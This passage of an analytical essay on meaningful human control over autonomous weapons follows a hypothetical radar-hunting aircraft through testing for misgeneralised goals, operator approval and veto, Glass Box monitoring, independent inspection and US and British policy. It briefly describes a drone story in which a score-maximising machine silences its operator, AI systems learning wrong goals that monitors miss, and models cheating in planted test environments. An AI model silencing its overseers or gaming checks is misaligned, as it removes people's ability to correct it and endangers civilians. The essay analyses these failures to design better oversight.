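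The story is therefore no evidence of how any drone behaves, but it illustrates a design choice. If a drone earns points for each destroyed target and may attack unless someone forbids it, silencing the operator raises its score. Requiring signed permission to attack removes that incentive, because a drone that silences its operator can't attack at all. In the radar mission, a renewable authority that lapses without contact removes most of the incentive, but not during the minutes before it lapses.

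### What tests can show about a learned goal

People cannot read a learned goal from a mission file, so they have to infer it from behaviour. A high success rate is weak evidence of what the goal is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels after the researchers had moved it, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline program. The trained program ran into the coin along the way rather than seeking it out.

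A useful test presents situations in which the intended goal and a suspected wrong goal lead to different actions. For the generator problem, testers need at least these scenes:

| Scene | Aircraft that has learned to attack radars | Aircraft that has learned to attack generators |
|---|---|---|
| Radar beside a generator | Strikes | Strikes |
| Radar alone | Strikes | Holds fire |
| Generator alone | Holds fire | Strikes |

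A thousand successful trials of the first scene would not distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues used the same principle to test whether their CoinRun program had learned to run to the wall at the end of the level or simply to run right. They made the wall permeable, and the program ran through it all 114 times it got there, which showed that it had learned to run right.

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If a fault appears with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an approximate upper limit on p:

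p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 faultless trials, the fault could still occur in about 1 per cent of cases. It takes about 30,000 faultless trials to show that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. These figures assume that the trials resemble the mission. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 games and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Good results in desert trials would therefore be weak evidence of how a weapon would behave in a town.

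Testers can also change the file to check whether it controls the aircraft. If they replace one radar type with another and the aircraft keeps attacking the first, its behaviour comes from training, not the file. A planner with a separate goal function is likely to pass, because it uses the file in every calculation. A single network that learned to fly and attack from examples may have learned to ignore part of the file, especially if that part never varied in training.

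Passing this test shows that the file influences the aircraft's behaviour in the tested scenes, but the aircraft could still mistake a harvester for a radar or pursue generators in other scenes. Because the recogniser and the planner determine how the aircraft carries out the instructions in the file, the signature should cover the tested versions of both programs as well as the file. If someone installs a new recogniser, the signature no longer matches, and the aircraft cannot arm itself until engineers have repeated the tests and the commander has signed again.

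## Human supervision during the mission

A signed file and a well-tested recogniser keep the aircraft to the goal it had at take-off. If that goal stops making sense during the flight, somebody has to notice and step in. Assigning a person to do this is the most direct way to fill the socio-technical gap, the empty block 5 in Verdiesen's grid. But Wood points out that someone who authorises every attack may still contribute almost nothing to the decisions.

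### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a test of control that does not depend on where the person is. The test is adapted from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help a neighbour fails the first requirement, and someone acting because of brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a weapon, its users and their procedures as one such mechanism, which must meet two conditions.

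The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. To test for this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and consider what would happen if things were different. If there were no radar in the field, the aircraft should not register one, and if the commander had a good reason to hold fire, the aircraft should hold fire. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it gave the right answers without tracking wolves. An aircraft that has learned to attack generators fails in the same way. An aircraft that detects a block of flats but has no rule about buildings also fails, because it tracks the fact without responding to the moral reason.

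The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person does not need to be present at the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the engineers know that the recogniser confuses combine harvesters with radars, but regard the weapon's use as the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility but believes the recogniser is reliable. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and here nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently do better. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor,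 Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, resistance to tampering, ability to comply with the law in that place and the training of its operators. They therefore want better training, and designs that make these checks practical for users.

### Ordering reasons by distance

A system can respond to some of its users' reasons and ignore others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour. They developed the scale for partly automated cars, but it fits the radar mission well:

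| Distance from the aircraft's behaviour | Reason | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Dive at this lorry now | An operator, if there is one |
| Further | Destroy the radars in the square within two hours | The commander |
| Further still | Stop the enemy's air raids on the ports | The government |
| Furthest | Spare civilians as far as possible | Society, through the law |

The reasons nearest to an action are the simplest, and more distant ones take effect through them. Delay alone does not make a reason distant. A rover on Mars may turn 14 minutes after someone on Earth tells it to, but that person's wish to turn it is still the nearest reason for its movement.

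Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors had missed. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his nearest reasons. He also wanted to arrive safely, but the car had no way to act on that once he stopped paying attention. It could have been designed to slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings.

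An armed aircraft with an attentive operator and a good radio link could have the same fault if it obeyed every command but did nothing sensible when the operator stopped sending commands. A weapon can also have the opposite fault, following a general plan while its users have little influence over the details. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that a definition of control that accepts this would count people as in control when they hold "very loose reins".

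### Can people have control if they cannot intervene?

Tracking requires a system to follow human reasons, but it does not specify whose reasons or when those people must have expressed them. A weapon may therefore be under the control of designers, legislators or a commander who set the goal hours earlier. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control mainly on how well a system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons, rather than on a direct causal link. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, likewise describes control that people can have without operating the machine.

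Suppose that in the radar mission, the 300-metre rule makes the aircraft wait to attack a radar lorry until it has left the flats. If the commander understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it, this flight seems to satisfy both conditions, although nobody could have called the aircraft back.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a conclusion similar to Wood's but set a higher standard, because tracking requires the weapon to respond correctly when the facts change. They think the robots of their time could not do this, and conclude that a weapon that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but disagree that existing targeting procedures will be enough for every future weapon.

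One criticism of control that ends at launch is that the commander can no longer act on a change of mind. In the earlier ceasefire example, the commander has a compelling reason to stop, but the aircraft cannot receive the order. On a strict reading, the tracking condition fails at that moment, because the aircraft's behaviour no longer varies with the commander's reasons. A defender can correctly reply that the aircraft still tracks the reasons the commander had at launch, but it may still kill people after the ceasefire.

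The theory can also count an unlawful attack as controlled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for such an attack may satisfy both conditions. This makes it easy to hold the commander responsible but does not help the victims. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning reasons that actually count in favour of an action, and that following the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic.

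Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that even when everyone has good intentions, reasons do not always favour one action. Waiting protects the residents of the flats, while striking now may protect a pilot who is due to fly past, and two conscientious officers could disagree about which matters more. If neither choice is clearly better, the software has no single answer to track. Kozlovski argues that this is also a problem for tracing. An operator could at least make the choice and answer for it, but if the software chooses, the commander may be unable to explain why it took one option over the other.

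### Matching control to the weapon's task

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that control at the planning stage separates a state's duty to protect civilians from its ability to do so. They want people to keep the three roles described earlier for every weapon: acting as a fail-safe, bearing criminal responsibility and making the decisions about human lives.

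They do not think one level of control suits every weapon. Requiring approval for each shot could make a ship's missile defence useless, while a power of veto may be too little for a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town. They therefore propose "bridge rules" in an if-then form. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where people use it and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

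| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning, or places known to have no civilians, such as open sea or desert |
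| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can veto | Purely defensive weapons that attack objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks alone after activation | Nowhere, unless the area and time are so small that the choice of target is really the user's |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A weapon may use level 3 or 4 only if states have agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use.

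The radar mission meets none of the three conditions. The aircraft is an offensive weapon that looks for crewed vehicles, the square contains a town, and the aircraft loiters, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. A person would therefore have to choose each target. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the same concern about the Harpy, whose targets can also move while it searches.

They also describe how the Royal Air Force reached a similar conclusion about its own Brimstone missile. The first version searched for targets by itself within an area set by its user. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had the missiles modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

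The strict default is the best feature of this model, because makers and users would have to justify each reduction in human control. It is also the hardest part to achieve, because it would need broad agreement among states, including those that most want such weapons. Another difficulty is that a rule that depends on civilians being absent works only if someone knows they are. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly guard against this by requiring an operator to approve attacks on people or crewed vehicles even in a desert, so that the operator can look before the weapon fires.

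### Who makes the moral decision, and when?

Engineers still have to design supervisors' work. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five designs, each of which makes different mental demands on people.

| Design | When people make the moral decisions | What they need | Example |
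|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | During the mission | An accurate picture of what is happening | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time control | During the mission, as a team | A complete picture between them | The Reaper, an armed drone with a pilot, a sensor operator and often other staff |
| Prior control | Beforehand, in precise instructions | The ability to foresee every morally important situation | The Harpy |
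| Goal-based control | Beforehand, by setting a goal | The same foresight, and knowledge of how the machine turns goals into actions | Fictional microdrones that kill a person from a photograph of their face |
| Human–machine teaming | Before and during the mission, as needed | Well-founded trust in the machine as a teammate | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

Van Diggelen and colleagues think that the Harpy can be under meaningful human control. They say that it searches for only two hours, so its users do not have to predict very far ahead, and that it is not meant for cities. The radar aircraft also flies for two hours, but over a town. The instruction "Clear the radars" would move it from prior to goal-based control, because the commander would also have to predict how the software will interpret "clear".

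Under prior control, whether people are in control depends on whether their forecast was accurate. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a drone that follows a route chosen to avoid a village's sacred buildings and meets an unexpected funeral procession. They say that such a failure of foresight could cause a loss of control. But two commanders might prepare equally carefully and launch identical aircraft, the first toward a square where displaced families have camped and the second toward a square where they have not. On this account, only the second commander had control, and neither commander could have known this at launch. Prior control is therefore a poor basis for deciding beforehand whether a launch is acceptable, unless the area is very predictable.

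Teaming would suit the radar mission best. The aircraft could fly without contact most of the time and call the operator when a moral question came up. Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that AI did not yet have the skills for this, such as inferring what a teammate knows and choosing when to communicate. The mission may not need those skills, though, because the aircraft could follow a fixed rule to request a decision whenever it detects people or buildings near a radar. The rule would miss some cases, but engineers could test it more easily than an AI's judgment about when to ask.

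### Do supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

A supervisor is useful only if they disagree with the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

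Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some of the advice wrong. The results below are for the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

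| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in training, which is a sensible way to treat advice. Kahn and colleagues read the last row as a sign that both groups distrust good advice, but judging by the totals, that row seems to include rounds in which the person had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right.

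The experiment suggests that training may help, although it cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets were also sitting at a computer, with no lives at stake. They had to identify each aircraft before they saw any advice, which probably helped them resist bad advice. Weapon designers could copy this by showing the operator the picture before the software's label.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral decisions, were more sceptical. None of those with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may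 trust a machine to recognise a target but not to judge right and wrong. They may also follow a machine without noticing, which a questionnaire would not reveal.

Automation bias depends a good deal on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their real jobs. Several of the studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the result.

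A careful supervisor can also have too much to watch. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 online participants to watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and report the colour of the one that disappeared. Participants did worse when the swarm had just grown by eight drones than when its size had stayed the same. They still rated their workload as high after the swarm shrank slightly. The study used no military participants or tasks, and software could easily report a missing drone. But the results suggest that a supervisor who can handle 16 drones may struggle when eight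 more arrive at once.

### Approving, vetoing or only aborting

A supervisor may have to approve an attack, may be able to veto it, or may only be able to change the goal or abort the whole mission. The main difference between approval and a veto is that if the supervisor does nothing, an aircraft that needs approval holds its fire, while one subject only to a veto strikes.

In the camera search described earlier, the recogniser flagged 4.5 radars and 4 other objects on average. Suppose the operator misses 20 per cent of the alerts and never rejects a real radar, but accepts a wrong identification in 10 per cent of the cases they examine, a little more often than the cadets were misled.

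wrong strikes with approval = 4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32

wrong strikes with a veto = (4 × 0.2) + 0.32 = 1.12

| Supervisor's power | Wrong strikes | Radars struck |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each attack | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| Veto an attack | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| Change the goal or abort | Up to 4 | Up to 4.5 |

In this example, moving from approval to a veto adds 0.9 correct strikes on radars and 0.8 wrong strikes. The inputs are invented, and they probably make the veto look better than it is. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that automation bias gets worse when people can only override decisions that a machine has already made. Kahn and colleagues could not test this, because their experiment measured whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to act without a prompt.

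A veto makes sense for a ship's gun, which has seconds to stop a missile and rarely threatens civilians. With faster weapons, the operator may not have time to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that a badly designed role can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. A veto also needs a rule for what the weapon does when it loses contact with the operator. If an aircraft treats a broken link as consent, an enemy can remove the veto by jamming the link, and the attacks will continue.

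A supervisor who can only change the goal or abort the mission has the lightest workload and may be able to direct many aircraft. They can enforce a ceasefire, or exclude a field once they learn that families are living there. But they do not see each target before the aircraft strikes it, so they cannot save the residents of the flats from one badly chosen attack. The supervisor therefore controls the goal during the flight but leaves the socio-technical gap largely open.

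An operator could handle the workload of approving each attack in the radar mission. One aircraft would produce 8.5 alerts in two hours, or about one every 14 minutes. If each alert took a minute to check, one person could in theory serve 14 aircraft, though in practice far fewer, because alerts would often arrive together. For the commander, the need for a working radio link is a better argument against approval than workload.

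## Independent monitoring and review

The operator who approves an attack and the commander who ordered it belong to the same armed force. An outside institution could check both, but Verdiesen found none that oversees a weapon while it is in use. Verdiesen adapted the Glass Box method to fill this gap and the gap in operators' control. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues proposed the method in *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) for AI systems that outsiders may be unable to inspect. The "glass box" is a set of limits on a system's inputs and outputs that people can check without looking inside the system.

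### From a value to a test

In the interpretation stage, people turn a value into norms, which are rules that require or forbid something, and then turn the norms into observable requirements. Each step has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of mortgage advice software that has to respect customers' privacy. From a customer's point of view, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already has might count as respecting privacy. The requirement is then that nobody enters any other personal data.

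People can interpret the same value in different ways. A fair mortgage decision might be one that balances the interests of the bank and the customer, treats similar customers alike, or does not depend on a sudden change of policy. The method requires people to write down which interpretation they chose, so that others can dispute it.

In the observation stage, a person or a program tests each requirement and reports any breach. A system that meets the requirements counts as following the norms, and therefore as respecting the value in that context. This works only for requirements that someone can check quickly and cheaply. Some norms are easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. For example, a bank can train a neural network on its past decisions, but it will struggle to check that the network's decisions never differ too much from those in similar cases.

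Verdiesen made two main changes for drones and weapons. The norms also apply to the operators, who might have to obtain an authorisation or complete a safety check, and a third stage, review, follows the flight. In this stage, a forum such as a court or parliamentary inquiry examines any breaches. The findings should then influence the norms for the next mission.

### One chain for the radar mission

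Suppose the planners of the radar mission start from the value "protect civilians". They derive the norm that the aircraft must not attack where the explosion is likely to hurt civilians. They then decide that, in this square and with this warhead, staying 300 metres away from inhabited buildings counts as following that norm. This could lead to the following requirements:

| When | Requirement | Test | If the test fails |
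|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | The aircraft carries a map of inhabited buildings based on pictures less than 24 hours old | An officer from outside the planning staff compares the map with the pictures | Nobody may launch the aircraft |
| During the flight | The aircraft attacks nothing within 300 metres of a building on the map | A separate program compares each aim point with the map | The program blocks the attack, records it and alerts the monitors if there is a radio link |
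| After the flight | No attack has killed or injured a civilian | Investigators compare the flight log with new pictures, hospital records and residents' accounts | A review body questions the planners |

Suppose the aircraft destroys a radar lorry beside the displaced families in the field, 600 metres from the nearest building. The flight meets the first two requirements and fails the third. The aircraft did everything the planners required, so the mistake was in the interpretation, where they treated distance from buildings as distance from civilians. The written chain helps reviewers find that mistake and correct it before the next flight.

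Reviewers will find such a mistake only if they look for harm as well as broken rules. If they only checked the log against the 300-metre rule, they would report no problems.

The planners also have to decide how specific to make the box. Aler Tubella and colleagues warn that too rough a box may rule out acceptable behaviour, while one that is too specific may stop the system from adapting. Banning attacks in the western half of the square would protect the town there, but also any radar in the empty fields around it. A list of ten permitted road junctions would be easy to check but useless once the radars moved elsewhere.

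### Why the weapon stays a closed box

Verdiesen treats the weapon itself as a closed box because makers often keep their software secret, and the people who have to act on the results may not have the technical knowledge to understand that software. A judge can see that an aircraft left its permitted area without knowing how its neural network works. The same checks can apply to weapons that use very different software.

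Monitors learn little about the goal a machine has encoded by checking that it obeys limits on area and distance. An aircraft that has learned to target generators can obey those limits just as well as one that targets radars, so monitors may notice nothing until it attacks a generator with no radar beside it.

Outputs are even less informative when the aircraft does not fire. It may have recognised a bus and correctly not attacked it, or it may have failed to notice a radar. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of each object the aircraft examined and how it classified it, which requires some access to the system's internal processing.

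Secrecy is a weaker reason for not inspecting an autonomous weapon's software than the reviewers' lack of expertise. An armed force that pays for a weapon can require access to its software in the contract, and a review body can hire engineers. With both, reviewers would still have to test whether the weapon had learned the wrong goal.

### The surveillance-drone case

In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) applied the method to an unarmed military drone that gathers intelligence. According to Verdiesen's thesis, not all the researchers involved were comfortable working on an armed one. The drone had to stay inside its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area where the enemy might interfere with its electronics. These norms came from existing practice in the Dutch Ministry of Defence, so the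 researchers did not have to derive them from values.

The model of the procedure is a Coloured Petri Net, a diagram in which tokens move from one state to the next when certain conditions hold. Before the flight, staff check that they have a map, that the weather is good and that they know the boundaries of the three areas. If any of these conditions is not met, the process loops back until it is. The staff then calculate a route, get approval, request a drone and fly the mission. Afterwards, a person compares the actual flight path with the planned route and the three norms, and records the results in a debrief report.

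The model shows that people can set norms and check them later without understanding the drone's software. Verdiesen and colleagues call it a toy example and report no trials with a real drone. The thesis suggests evaluating the model with software that explores every state the model can reach, or by asking experts whether it resembles real missions, but leaves both to future research.

All three norms concern the drone's position, which is among the easiest things to check. The drone attacks nothing, so the case provides no evidence that the method can handle distinction or proportionality. The check after the flight uses the same criteria as the one before it, so it would not reveal errors in the criteria.

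The case doesn't include an independent institution either. In the thesis's version, the drone is the actor that has to account for what happened, and the mission debrief is the forum. But accountability requires an actor that can explain and justify its conduct, which a drone cannot do, and a debrief within the armed forces is not outside oversight. For a real mission, the actors should be the commander, the planners and the drone's manufacturer, and the forum should be a body that none of them controls.

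Of the three remedies that Verdiesen and her colleagues proposed, the thesis mainly pursued the monitoring process in block 2, together with technical verification in block 8. It did not develop a way for operators to control particular actions or an onboard mechanism to control the goal. Its diagram treats block 5 as part of the closed box. Because the simulation assumes no contact with the drone, it improves the review but provides neither form of control during the flight.

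### The expert panels

Verdiesen also ran two online panels to find out which values people consider important. She invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons and related fields. Fourteen took part, and 12 of them gave usable answers. About a third were researchers, and the others worked in policy, industry, the Dutch Ministry of Defence and a non-governmental organisation.

The panels considered the armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear bombs from a road. Participants listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses. They then chose the values relevant to each response, discussed them as a group and ranked the responses again.

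| What the drone does when it detects people aiming weapons | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the soldiers and takes no further action | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Also identifies the people's faces with 99 per cent confidence, and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises the weapons and attacks | 4 | 5 |
| Also identifies the people's faces with 99 per cent confidence, and attacks | 5 | 4 |
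| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen concludes from the change in fourth and fifth place that discussing values alters people's preferences. The evidence is weak because there were only 12 participants and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. Most participants said they had not changed their ranking, or had not meant to. The preferences that stayed the same are more informative. In both rounds, the panels preferred a warning to a request for permission, and a request for permission to an automatic attack.

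Participants in the discussion also disagreed about the figure of 99 per cent. Military participants thought it made the drone more reliable, while a computer vision expert considered it too uncertain. The choice of panel members could therefore change a requirement that later determines whom a weapon attacks. None of the groups that Verdiesen lists represents people who live where such weapons fly.

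The participants chose values such as safety, proportionality, predictability and accountability. Verdiesen asked four other experts to review the results, and the two who replied found them useful for their work. But the simulation used the ministry's existing rules rather than norms based on the panels' values, so no one in this research has tested a requirement derived from a value that a panel chose.

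### TNO's feedback loop

A requirement can also become outdated, because enemies adapt, engineers update software and public opinion changes. Heijnen and colleagues at TNO propose a "socio-technical feedback loop" for revising goals and requirements throughout a system's life. It consists of four connected loops:

- **Governance** sets laws, policies and principles, and usually changes most slowly.
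- **Design** decides what the people and the machine should each do, and turns values into specifications.
- **Development** builds and tests the system, and trains the people who will use it.
- **Operation** covers setting up the system for a mission, using it and reviewing what happened.

Each slower loop sets limits for the faster ones, and experience from the faster loops informs decisions in the slower ones. After the deaths in the field, for example, the commander could immediately exclude places where displaced people gather. Engineers could train the recogniser to detect tents, and designers could replace the rule about buildings with one about people. If the problem continued, the government could ban the weapon from inhabited areas.

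Heijnen and colleagues illustrate monitoring and review with a military base in a city that attackers target with car bombs. The base commander authorises guns that fire automatically inside a fixed zone after a guard orders them to. A weapon review before the guns are first used leads to requirements for the operators' screens and for automatic responses to failures. Once the guns are in service, staff compare incidents with public values and can then change the training, the design or even the ethical guidelines.

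The loop is better suited to correcting the next mission than to controlling the current one. Of the fifteen methods and functions that Heijnen and colleagues list, eleven take more than a day to affect the system's behaviour, two take between ten seconds and a day, and two take less than ten seconds. The four faster ones all depend on an operator or a human teammate, not on a regulator or other outsider.

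Heijnen and colleagues also identify a neglected period between development and use, when people configure the system for a particular mission. In the radar mission, planners choose the target criteria and the search area during this period. Heijnen and colleagues say that methods to support this work are lacking, although it determines much of the goal that the machine receives.

Outside participation is also difficult because campaign groups may fear that working with the armed forces will compromise their independence, and some may lack the time or money. Heijnen and colleagues want to give everyone involved the right information and the power to act, but they do not specify who could force an unwilling ministry to change a requirement. Unless someone has that power, the ministry can ignore the feedback.

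### Could an outsider oversee a weapon in wartime?

The Netherlands already has an independent body that oversees secret operations and can stop some of them. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) supervises the country's civilian and military intelligence agencies. Since July 2024, a temporary law has let it halt unlawful conduct during certain investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes, and order the agencies to destroy the data. Ministers can appeal its decisions to the Council of State, the highest general administrative court.

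Armed forces can object that outsiders might reveal their plans or the weapon's weaknesses. But staff at the CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence review committee, work with secret files and leave sensitive details out of its public reports, and a weapons inspectorate could do the same. An ally's secrets are harder to deal with. The Dutch had to rely on American intelligence for their airstrike on Hawija, Iraq, and a Dutch inspectorate would have no right to search American files.

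**Access to data.** Dutch law gives the CTIVD direct access to the agencies' information, so it does not depend only on what they choose to hand over. The ministry took years to find the Hawija video, which shows why direct access matters. For autonomous weapons, the inspectorate could keep its own copy of every signed mission file and every flight log that survives the attack.

Good records can also inspire too much confidence. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes an unrelated framework, also called Glassbox, that puts a layer of explicit reasoning around a language model. The paper warns that institutions may give these orderly, auditable records more authority than the model's answers alone, so that mistakes in the underlying rules do more damage. An inspectorate therefore needs evidence from the ground as well as the weapon's log.

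The comparison with cyber investigations is weakest on speed. A cyber investigation can last for months, and an agency can delete data it should not have collected, but nobody can undo an air strike. An inspector who had to judge every attack would need the same live picture and radio link as the operator, and would often be too late.

Defenders of outside oversight can reply that inspectors do not have to judge every attack. They could approve the software and the standard target criteria beforehand, then examine a sample of flights and ground the aircraft if they find a serious fault. Verdiesen accepts random checks as a compromise when thorough ones would delay operations. If inspectors examine 10 per cent of flights at random and always recognise a fault when they see one, their chance of finding it after *k* faulty flights is:

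chance of finding the fault = 1 − 0.9^k

after 10 faulty flights: 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

after 22 faulty flights: 1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90 per cent

If inspectors check one flight in ten at random, the first faulty flight they examine will be, on average, the tenth to occur. Random checks are useful against recurring mistakes, such as a recogniser that wrongly flags combine harvesters, but they offer little protection against a single disaster. Inspectors should also examine every flight after which someone reports civilian harm.

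A commander can argue that an inspector who grounds autonomous aircraft during a battle may leave pilots exposed to enemy radars, and won't have to answer for their deaths. This objection is serious, but less so if inspectors can only suspend a particular version of the software or a set of target criteria between flights, because the commander can still use other weapons. A rapid appeal would limit the damage from a mistaken suspension. Defences against incoming missiles might need an exemption, since switching them off could get a ship's crew killed.

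Inspectors with no power to stop a weapon's use could still publish their findings, and parliament could act on them. That would support accountability but might leave a dangerous weapon in use for months. Letting inspectors suspend the weapon between flights is a reasonable compromise. Suspension would come too late for the first family that a badly chosen rule failed to protect, but it could prevent further deaths.

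People who understand these weapons have often worked for the armed forces or for manufacturers. Without them, an inspectorate may miss technical faults, but if it has no other members, it may be too sympathetic to their former colleagues. Verdiesen wants review committees to include non-governmental organisations, industry and citizens' groups. This would bring in more points of view, but a manufacturer should not have a vote on whether its own product was at fault, though it could give evidence.

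The Dutch House of Representatives nominates candidates for the CTIVD and ministers choose among them, so the agencies do not pick their own supervisors. A weapons inspectorate would need similar appointment rules, as well as its own budget and staff whose careers did not depend on the defence ministry. It would still answer to only one side's parliament. An international body could represent the residents of the square better, but a country at war is unlikely to give such a body live access to its weapons.

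## National policy and international rules on setting the goal

Anyone who sets an autonomous weapon's goal needs a standard to judge it against, as would a weapons inspectorate. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in every war, but they do not specify how large a search area may be or who may change it. Governments have so far set these details in their own policies, and for more than a decade they have argued in Geneva over whether to agree on common rules.

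### Two national policies

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that, to meet this standard, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand.

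The directive is more exact about time and place. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. The aircraft in the radar mission must therefore stop or get new instructions when it reaches the edge of the square or the end of its two hours, and without a radio link it can only stop. But the directive sets no maximum period or area, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search of a whole province meets this requirement as easily as one who intends a ten-minute search of a bay.

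Testing covers more of the goal, because engineers must show that the weapon works as people expect in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Tests of the radar aircraft ought to include crews who switch off their radars or set out decoy transmitters. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, engineers must test it again.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer, must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A similar panel must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones with no autonomous mode and supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),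 notes that the revision also created a working group on autonomous weapons. The reviews apply to a type of weapon, so the panel would approve the radar aircraft once, and commanders would then choose the squares.

Lawyers were still using the 2023 version in 2026. Sari took the American definition from it, and a July analysis in Just Security argued that its definitions did not need an overhaul.

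British policy, published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A British officer, like an American one, could therefore comply by approving the mission parameters before take-off. The American policy differs mainly in that it names the officials who must approve a weapon and requires the weapon to operate within the time and place the operator intends.

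Britain took a similar position in Geneva in 2026. Its delegate argued that direct human controls are only one part of what the law may require, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate said that people have to make the legal judgements, and armed forces can then put them into effect through the weapon's settings, its surroundings and the way they govern its use.

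### The elements of September 2026

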